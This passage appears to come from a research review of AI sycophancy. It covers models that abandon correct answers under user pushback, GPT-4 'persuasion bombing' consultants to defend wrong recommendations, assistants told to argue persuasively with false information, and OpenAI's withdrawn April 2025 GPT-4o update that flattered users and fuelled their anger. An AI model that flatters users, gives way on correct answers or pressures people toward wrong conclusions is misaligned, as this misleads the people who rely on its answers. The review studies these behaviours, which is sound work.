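Users of a model that never flips get no such warning, and that model can be wrong too. Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged the employees' 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

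When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics and arguments for it. If they persisted, it apologized, praised them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept the recommendation. When they objected further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. According to Walsh, GPT-4 did this even when its suggestions were wrong.

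This behaviour would pass a stability test because the answer never changed. But the consultants were trying to check the answer, and the model responded with more reasons to accept it. Its apologies and praise also resemble what a model says when it changes its answer, so a user can't tell from tone alone whether it has changed its position.

The article doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so it is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded than of how its responses affected people's decisions. GPT-4's behaviour also differs from that of the closely related GPT-4-Turbo, which gave up many of its right answers in Chang's experiment. A model that gives up its answers to short questions may still defend an open-ended recommendation.

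Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured the effect on users more directly. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In full conversations, the assistant was GPT-4.5, told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary.

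In the first four discussions, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the right answer after each discussion, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

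| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table excludes students in the third experiment who saw only a one-line hint.

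Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the assistant made no detectable difference to how careful students were on the fifth. The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be due to chance.

The students could sometimes recognise bad arguments. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them in 81% of cases when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But their resistance to its false claims did not carry over to the next question.

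Feedback helped students rely less on a bad assistant, but it also made a good one more likely to mislead them when it was wrong. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been right four times talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% for an assistant that had always been wrong. Students had good reason to trust the accurate assistant, but that trust misled them on the one question it got wrong.

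Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers in a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback. Decision-makers settled on the AI's assigned answer in 83% of conversations and the human's in 65%. On the final question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

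These persuasion rates are probably higher than a simply mistaken chatbot's would be, because the assistant had instructions to win the argument. It also conceded occasionally, and for the fourth experiment the researchers removed the six questions on which it had done so most often.

More importantly, the experiments varied the assistant's accuracy, not its stability. They show that people can keep following a bad adviser when nothing reveals its errors. When an assistant changes its answer, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so the change might give users some of the feedback they lacked. To test that, researchers would need to compare a firm assistant with a wavering one that is wrong equally often.

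### Why average trust is a poor measure

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a model and then compare group averages, but these averages can look perfect even when people trust the wrong answers.

Suppose that a user challenges 300 of a model's answers. Two thirds of them survive, and 85% of the survivors are right. The other third change, and 55% of the changed answers are right. Overall accuracy is then

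⅔ × 85% + ⅓ × 55% = 75%

If a user is 75% confident in every answer, her average confidence matches the model's accuracy. But she is 10 points under-confident in the answers the model kept under pressure and 20 points over-confident in those it changed. The table compares her with two other users who have the same average confidence. Each user looks up any answer she is less than 75% confident in, and a lookup always reveals an error if there is one.

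| User | Confidence in surviving answers | Confidence in changed answers | Average confidence | Answers looked up | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all answers alike | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 of 75 |
| Doubts changed answers | 85% | 55% | 75% | 100 | 45 of 75 |
| Prefers changed answers | 70% | 85% | 75% | 200 | 30 of 75 |

The user who doubts changed answers has confidence that matches the model's accuracy in both groups. The user who prefers changed answers takes a flip as a sign of careful thought, and she looks up twice as many answers but finds fewer errors. All three users would get the same score on a survey of average trust, so the survey couldn't show whether people take flips as a warning or are misled by them.

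A fall in average trust is just as ambiguous. If wavering lowers the first user's confidence in every answer to 65%, her confidence becomes more accurate for the answers the model changed but is now 20 points too low for the answers the model kept.

How much a user should discount a changed answer also depends on the model. A rough calculation from Chang's results, which treats each judgment as a choice between two answers, suggests that about 95% of the answers GPT-5.2 kept were right, compared with 42% of those it changed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 53% and 2%. Someone who switched between these models would have to adjust how much they trusted both kept and changed answers.

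People's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, discussing the fifth question raised students' average confidence from 21 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants were no less confident in their own answers if Theta was wrong. Their confidence averaged 5.47 out of 7 when it was wrong and 5.26 when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers may have seemed more plausible than usual.

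### When reported trust and reliance part

A better trust survey would measure trust separately for answers the model kept and answers it changed, but it would still record what people say, not what they do. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback noticed that the worst assistant made more mistakes, rating how often it was incorrect at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the assistant that had always been right. They then followed the two almost equally often (89% and 90%). With feedback, the gap was wider in both the ratings (5.6 and 3.0) and how often students followed the assistants (61% and 95%).

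Students may have had a vague suspicion that was too weak to outweigh a fluent argument about the question in front of them. Or they may have formed the opinion only when they answered the final survey.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants decided, talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks, and decided again. Of those who first approved the budget, 54–60% then rejected it, depending on the assistant's style.

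People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. The reason is unclear, but Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their own ability to judge the advice, or used it without thinking highly of the assistant. A survey of trust alone would have shown their scepticism but not their greater tendency to defer.

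When the assistant used a warm tone with praise and emojis, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less. Explanations tailored to their job or hobbies had about the same effect, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. None of these changes had a detectable effect on people's decisions. The study can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much, because the scenario had no correct answer.

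Trust still predicts reliance in some settings. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row, each with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When they disagreed with the AI on the next problem, those with higher trust switched to its answer more often. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across three versions of the test.

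Those correlations overstate how well a trust rating predicts one person's next decision, because the researchers compared averages of all decisions made at each level of trust, which hides much of the variation between people. Participants also received feedback after every problem. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust and reliance moved together only when participants received feedback, so feedback may keep them aligned. Outside the laboratory, people often don't learn until much later whether a chatbot was right, and sometimes they never find out.

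Both high and low trust caused errors among the doctors. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A wavering model that moved doctors from high to low trust could therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more right ones.

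A model can also express doubt without changing its answer. In a further experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add reasons why its recommendation might be wrong whenever a user's trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and decisions became more accurate. Adding the reasons to every recommendation worked less well. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting users who always saw them did worse than those who never did, perhaps because people stop reading warnings that appear every time. Flips could become less useful in the same way if a model changes its answer after almost any objection, because users couldn't tell from a flip whether the original answer was weak.

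## Do scores measured on a model predict how its users fare?

To find out whether a score predicts harm, researchers have to score a model and then observe people using it. Psychologists validate their tests in a similar way. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, for which researchers compared people's answers to the item on suicide with later suicide attempts and deaths. The paper proposes treating benchmarks like such tests, with each model as a test-taker.

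Testing whether a model's score predicts how its users fare requires many models, each with a score and a group of users. Three studies come close, but none gave people more than two different models.

### One model with four personas

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four assistants from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

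- Objective: judge claims on their merits, keep a position unless the user gives a genuine reason to change it, and skip unnecessary praise.
- Baseline: no added instructions.
- Soft-sycophantic: agree first, raise concerns gently, and treat pushback as a strong reason to revise.
- Hard-sycophantic: never say that the user is wrong, and back down when the user objects.

Without pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions, so the instructions hardly affected accuracy there. Naveed and Fain then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept challenging its answer and arguing for a different one. Final accuracy ranged from 81.9% for the objective persona to 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

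The researchers then randomly assigned people to the personas. One group of 200 discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard. Another 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from the assistant. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being shown which persona had given the feedback.

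| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that strengthened the person's opinion | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
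| Average improvement in the emails | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Across the four personas, accuracy under pressure varied by 73 points, but the share of discussions that changed someone's opinion varied by only about 3 points. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

People did rate the assistants differently. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona about 0.5 points less trustworthy than the baseline (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78), 0.8 points less respectful and 0.6 points less satisfying. They rated the two sycophantic personas about the same as the baseline, even though both were much less accurate under pressure. Trust therefore didn't fall steadily as accuracy fell. It was higher at 59.6% accuracy than at 81.9%, with no detectable difference between 59.6% and 8.7%.

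This doesn't show that stability itself makes users trust a model less. The objective persona also had instructions to be brief and to withhold praise, and Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. The participants were also discussing policy rather than factual questions, so they couldn't learn how well their assistant held on to right answers.

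### What the missing differences can rule out

A study that finds no detectable difference may simply have had too few participants to find one. With n people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With about 50 people per persona, that is 0.56 standard deviations. The comparison would miss an effect half that size about 70% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 200 people per persona.

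This formula is only a rough guide to the study's sensitivity, because Naveed and Fain observed each person two or three times and adjusted for their starting points. For the emails, their confidence intervals are more informative. After adjustment, final emails written with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than those with the baseline, with an interval from −0.13 to +0.18. This rules out a large effect, but not an advantage of 0.18 points, which would be more than half the average improvement across all personas (0.30 points).

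The results on opinions are less precise. With about 150 discussions per persona, the difference between any two personas would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, even if all the discussions were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person had three discussions, which are likely to resemble one another.

Counting changes also hides their direction. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals. If most participants initially supported the proposals, the persona may have talked some of them out of their views, which would fit its lower share of strengthened opinions. It also had about five times the baseline's odds of lowering someone's confidence. However, the interval is wide (1.9 to 13.6), and the overall test across personas was not quite significant after correction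 for multiple outcomes (p = 0.056).

The main limitation is that the tasks gave flips little chance to do harm, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. In terms of the harm formula, TruthfulQA measures how well a persona keeps right answers when a user challenges them. A discussion of plastic bans has no right answer for the model to abandon, and someone who wants feedback on an email has little reason to keep objecting to the feedback. The writing task also left limited room for improvement, because 64% of participants described their written English as advanced. The experiment shows that a large difference in accuracy under pressure need not carry over to other uses of the same model, but it can't show that flips are harmless to people who depend on a factual answer.

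Even the size of the difference between the personas depends on the benchmark. On the "Are you sure?" test by Sharma and colleagues, the rate of incorrect answer changes ranged only from 4.2% for the objective persona to 15.4% for the hard-sycophantic one. Someone who saw only this test would have expected much smaller differences among users.

Final accuracy on TruthfulQA also doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer. The objective persona changed its answer on about 29% of questions in the first two recorded turns, but only 18% of its final answers were wrong. It therefore ended with the right answer on at least a third of the questions where it had changed its answer, which means some of the changes either corrected an error or were temporary.

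A third benchmark matches the users' ratings better. Naveed and Fain asked each persona for feedback on a piece of work, with and without the user saying "I really like" it. Excluding ties, the remark made the feedback more positive in 95% of comparisons for the baseline, 92% for the soft-sycophantic persona, 90% for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65% for the objective persona. The users also rated the first three personas similarly and the objective one differently. With only four personas this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a benchmark may predict users' reactions better when it measures behaviour they see.

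### One-sided advice and people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a much larger sample and included people who had no chatbot. This is the 1,500-person experiment whose abstract Human Progress quoted. The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, deciding how much money to share with a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier economics study so that they couldn't select ones likely to produce a particular result.

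In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked with a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version had instructions meant to make it behave like an ordinary consumer chatbot, and a more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

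Conlon and Schwardmann scored the chatbot by the arguments it raised. They listed considerations for and against each choice, such as the stock fund's higher expected return, and had a judge model mark which ones the chatbot mentioned. The judge's labels matched those of human raters 79% of the time, while the raters' labels matched one another's 73% of the time. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the choice the person was leaning toward, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

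To measure the effect on choices, the researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that some lean towards the stock fund and others towards savings. If the chatbot reinforces both leanings, the two groups' final choices will be further apart than they would have been without it. If it gives both groups reasons to reconsider, their choices will be closer together. The effect of the chatbot is therefore

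change in the gap = (change among people leaning up) − (change among people leaning down)

where "up" means towards the higher number, such as more money in the stock fund. With the ordinary chatbot, choices fell by 0.113 standard deviations among people leaning up and rose by 0.103 among people leaning down. The gap changed by −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216, so choices moved closer together.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
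|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that support the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change compared with no chat | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by about a fifth, even though it favoured each person's leaning. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect. The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of those estimates were individually distinguishable from zero, even at a lenient threshold.

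A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because some people's first leanings were right for them. On the seven tasks with correct answers, though, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The size of the main effect depends on how the researchers treat three tasks with only two options, where people who lean towards one can only move away from it. When the researchers measured people's certainty about their choices in those tasks instead of the choices themselves, the overall effect fell to about 0.14.

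Few specialists expected this result. Before seeing it, 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted how the chatbot would behave and how it would affect people's choices. Most (85%) correctly expected it to be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly said that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart, even though the survey described all 30 tasks. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart, which is what happened.

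### Right about differences, wrong about direction

The score still predicted differences in what people chose. Across all 60 combinations of task and chatbot version, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the larger the share of supporting arguments, the less the chatbot brought choices together. The pattern also held when they scored only the chatbot's reply to a standard opening message, which required no human participants and gave users no chance to steer the conversation. For every 10 additional percentage points of supporting arguments in that reply, the chatbot reduced the gap by about 0.07 standard deviations less (p = 0.004).

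Yet the same score misleads anyone who reads it as a direct measure of harm. If 62% of the arguments support the user, it seems natural to expect the user to become more extreme. A straight line through the averages for the two chatbot versions shows why this inference fails. As the supporting share rises from 62.0% to 77.3%, the effect rises from −0.216 to −0.033, which is a slope of

0.183 / 15.3 = 0.012 standard deviations per percentage point

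On that line, the effect is −0.36 when the arguments are evenly balanced and reaches zero when about 80% of them support the user. Advice would then start to push choices apart near 80%, not 50%. This is only an illustration, since two averages can't establish that the relationship is linear or exactly where it crosses zero.

The slope measures how much one-sidedness matters, while the height of the line depends on everything else a conversation does for the user. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people tend to overlook considerations against their own leaning, so a few opposing arguments can influence them more than many supporting ones. People may also discount flattery. They made fewer errors on tasks with correct answers, which suggests that they learned something useful. Extra time to think is a less likely explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks on which people spent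 longer.

A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot mainly needs the slope, and choosing by this score would have correctly ruled out the more sycophantic version. But finding out whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one also requires the height of the line, and that requires a comparison with people who had no chatbot. A stability score has the same limitation. It might correctly rank two models by the harm their flips cause, but it doesn't measure the benefit of their first answers.

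Participants stated their leaning in the opening message, before the chatbot had taken a position it could abandon, so this result is not evidence for flip rates. Conlon and Schwardmann also scored agreement and flattery. Both were related to the effect on choices, but the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor and flattery the weakest. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does.

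### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people more certain that they were in the right, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought opposing choices closer together. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams compared and measured, and Conlon and Schwardmann's data alone could support four different conclusions.

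| Comparison | Outcome | Result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot against no chatbot | Choices | 0.22 closer together |
| More sycophantic chatbot against no chatbot | Choices | No detectable change |
| More sycophantic chatbot against ordinary chatbot | Choices | 0.18 further apart |
| More sycophantic chatbot against no chatbot | Confidence in the initial leaning | 0.12 further apart |

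The third row is closest to Cheng's experiments, because both compare a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one. Without their no-chatbot group, Conlon and Schwardmann could have reported only that sycophancy makes people's choices diverge. Cheng's experiments had no such group, but those of Rathje and colleagues did. Conlon and Schwardmann note that in the latter, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, whereas models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

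The last row shows that the result also depends on which outcome is measured. The more sycophantic chatbot had little effect on people's choices but made them more confident in their initial leaning. In tasks without a correct answer, it also raised their confidence that they had chosen well by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced their errors no more than the ordinary chatbot did, and perhaps less. Sycophancy therefore seems to affect confidence more readily than choices. Much of the other evidence of harm, including Cheng's, concerns confidence or intentions.

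The kind of task may explain some of the remaining difference. In a savings decision, the chatbot can point out risks and returns that the user overlooked. In a quarrel, it usually hears only one side, so it may have less to add. Conlon and Schwardmann name politics and personal conflict as areas where sycophancy might do more damage. We can't tell from their moral tasks whether it does. The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect was −0.07 on those tasks (95% interval −0.21 to +0.07) and −0.16 on the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Moral tasks such as sharing $3 with a stranger are also very different from personal conflicts such as deciding whether to apologize to a friend.

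In the two studies that scored the model and observed its users, extra sycophancy didn't detectably raise users' ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. Naveed and Fain's participants rated neither sycophantic persona detectably higher than the baseline. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most users want. These results also mean that a developer couldn't tell from users' ratings that a model had become much less stable.

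### Predicting from one model to another

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. The researchers conclude that existing models aren't sycophantic enough to push people's choices apart.

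That conclusion may be true, but it is an untested prediction based on the score, because no participant used any of those 54 models. It assumes that two equally one-sided models would affect people equally, even if one gives more useful arguments or expresses them more persuasively. The scores are also less precise than they look, because in 24% of cases the judge found no relevant argument in a reply and the researchers entered a supporting share of 50%. This pulls the models' averages towards the middle.

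The two models that people did use show how much the effect can vary.

| Effect on the gap between choices | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.12 | +0.05 |

The same extra instruction changed the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations with GPT-4o and 0.32 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction more fully, in which case its score could account for the difference, but four combinations of model and instructions are too few to show that. The 60 combinations behind the main correlation vary the task and the instructions but average over the two models. They therefore show which tasks and instructions are likely to make a chatbot influence people more, but they can't be used to compare one chatbot with another.

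### When people use the models that benchmarks rank

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study of accuracy, provides the closest available comparison between models' scores and users' results. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, to measure how often two models answered correctly on their own, how often people did, and how often people did with help from one of the models. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and could write to the chatbot however they liked.

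Tested on its own, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. People who used GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people who used Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried to answer without help. The benchmark correctly predicted which model's users would be more accurate but greatly overestimated the difference.

The model's accuracy on a question was also a weak guide to its users' accuracy on that question. The correlation was about 0.45. If users had been right exactly as often as the model on each question, it would have been around 0.9, allowing for the limited number of answers per question.

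One reason is that people often don't give the model the benchmark question as written. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer although GPT-4o, on its own, had answered the question correctly every time. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Many of these users had asked a related but different question or left out information the model needed.

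Users can also correct a model's mistakes, and they did so especially often with Llama. They therefore lost some of the stronger model's advantage and made up for some of the weaker model's errors, which narrowed the difference. As in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, access to a chatbot helped on average. Among people who first tried a question alone, using a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right ones wrong.

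Flip rates could overstate differences between models in the same way. If users catch many of an unstable model's bad flips, their final answers may be nearly as good as those of people who use a steadier model. But a test that uses only "Are you sure?" could understate the risk, because real users often name the answer they favour, and Gupta and colleagues found that small models flip more when the objection names an answer.

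Benchmark scores can come closer to users' accuracy when the benchmark is more like real use. In Chang and colleagues' study, scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points when the models had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, and by 10 points when they could answer freely.

Simulating the user worked less well. Chang and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a person trying to answer a question with a chatbot's help, then compared its results with real users' on questions set aside for testing.

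| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone, in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user predicted real users' accuracy less well than the model's own accuracy did. It didn't reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. After training on real conversations, it was the best predictor of the three methods, though only slightly better than Llama's own accuracy.

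The scripted objections in stability tests also simulate a user, one who repeats the same doubt on schedule even when a real person would have accepted the first answer, given up or looked elsewhere. The simulated user in Naveed and Fain's pressure test also kept arguing, whereas their real participants exchanged an average of only 3.4 messages and replies per policy discussion. A persona that gives way under persistent pressure could therefore score very badly even if most of its users never press it that hard.

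## What does the record of deployed systems show?

Scripted users keep objecting for longer than most participants in experiments do, so it matters how people and chatbots behave in ordinary use. The evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own products and logs of real conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

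The update combined several changes, including ways to make more use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of a user. One change added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, similarly attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

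OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before a message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so memory in ChatGPT may have a larger or smaller effect.

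Before the launch, OpenAI had evidence from an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
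| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision. The episode shows that people can approve of a version that its developer considers bad for them. It is weaker evidence of harm, because neither account reports what any of the about 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week came to believe or did as a result of the update.

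### Would a pressure test have caught it?

Any answer must be inferred from OpenAI's description. A reward based on users' ratings could plausibly have made the model more likely to change its answers when challenged, and a comparison with the previous version might have shown a higher flip rate.

But most of the behaviour OpenAI describes can occur without the user challenging the model. A model can praise a reckless plan in its first reply and still insist, after ten objections, that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Naveed and Fain's hard-sycophantic persona also did far worse under prolonged pressure than on the "Are you sure?" test, so a short test could have missed a problem that a longer one would have exposed. A test in which an angry user seeks approval for an impulsive decision would probably have been more useful than either.

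A bad score might not have stopped the launch, since OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its testers. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or its replacement.

### How often users challenge an answer

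The harm formula includes the chance that a user challenges an answer. Benchmarks don't measure this chance, but three studies of real conversations give some idea of it.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate, most of them with ChatGPT or similar assistants. A language model labelled how users responded to 489,283 answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) covers ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly contradicted or endorsed a position the user had stated. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

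| Study | What counts as a challenge | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Lin | Asking for confirmation or evidence, disputing the answer, or correcting it | 28.7% of replies to a claim or recommendation |
| Huang | Doubting, disputing or rejecting the answer, or insisting on one's own position | 20.5% of replies after a contradiction, 8.2% after an endorsement |
| Anthropic | Pushing back at some point in the conversation | 21% of conversations about relationships, 15% on average in other areas |

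The first figure overstates the chance that a user will challenge any given answer, because it leaves out replies that don't respond to a claim. It falls to about 22% as a share of all answers that received a reply, and to about 18% if each conversation also ended with one answer that nobody replied to. Many of these challenges aren't pressure in the strict sense, since the user may have asked for a source or supplied a correction with evidence. But the labelling model may also have missed some challenges. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it found, but didn't look for others.

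Huang's 20.5% also needs adjusting. It covers only people who replied. In a smaller sample that included people who left without replying, 14% pushed back after a contradiction. The contradictions were unusually explicit. But the judge model may have missed some disagreements, since it identified only about 45% of those in a separate public dataset.

The average also doesn't show how conversations differ. Biswas and Lin found that checking and challenging were concentrated in some of them, so a model that easily changes its answers under pressure could pose a considerable risk to a minority of users and almost none to the rest.

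### Do users challenge the right answers or the wrong ones?

Flips do more good when users mostly challenge wrong answers. In the earlier example of a model that was right 80% of the time, flips improved decisions because users challenged wrong answers six times as often as right ones. Real users seem to be much less selective. When the assistant contradicted them, they pushed back in 19.3% of cases where a judge model rated the assistant correct and 23.8% of cases where it rated the assistant incorrect. With another judge model and a smaller sample, the figures were 13.8% and 26.6%.

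These rates give a rough idea of when flips would help. Suppose that right and wrong answers flip equally often when challenged, that every question has two possible answers, and that users treat all flips alike. If q₁ is the chance that a user challenges a right answer and q₂ the chance that a user challenges a wrong one, gains and losses balance at an accuracy of

q₂ / (q₁ + q₂)

This is 55% with the first pair of rates and 66% with the second. Flips would do more harm than good for any model with accuracy above this level, unless it changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. The estimate is crude because the two judge models often disagreed about correctness (kappa 0.52), and some contradictions judged "incorrect" were unwarranted refusals to help.

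The same study shows how a simulated user can distort a stability test. Given the same conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna disputed 21.1% of the contradictions judged correct and 48.8% of those judged incorrect. It seemed to be checking facts, even when this meant arguing against the opinion it was supposed to hold. A test with Luna as the user would put more pressure on wrong answers than real people do, which would make flipping look more beneficial than it is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted more like real users to whether the assistant agreed with them, but they pushed back far too often, after 50% and 43% of contradictions respectively.

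### What the model does after a challenge

Anthropic's study also used an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without pushback. In one example, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its assessment after they pushed back.

The difference fits the laboratory finding that pressure makes models yield, but it probably overstates the effect. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, so conversations with pushback had an additional way to count as sycophantic. Pushback was also more common when people asked about relationships, where sycophancy was high overall (25%). And because the grader labelled whole conversations, some of the sycophancy may have come before the pushback.

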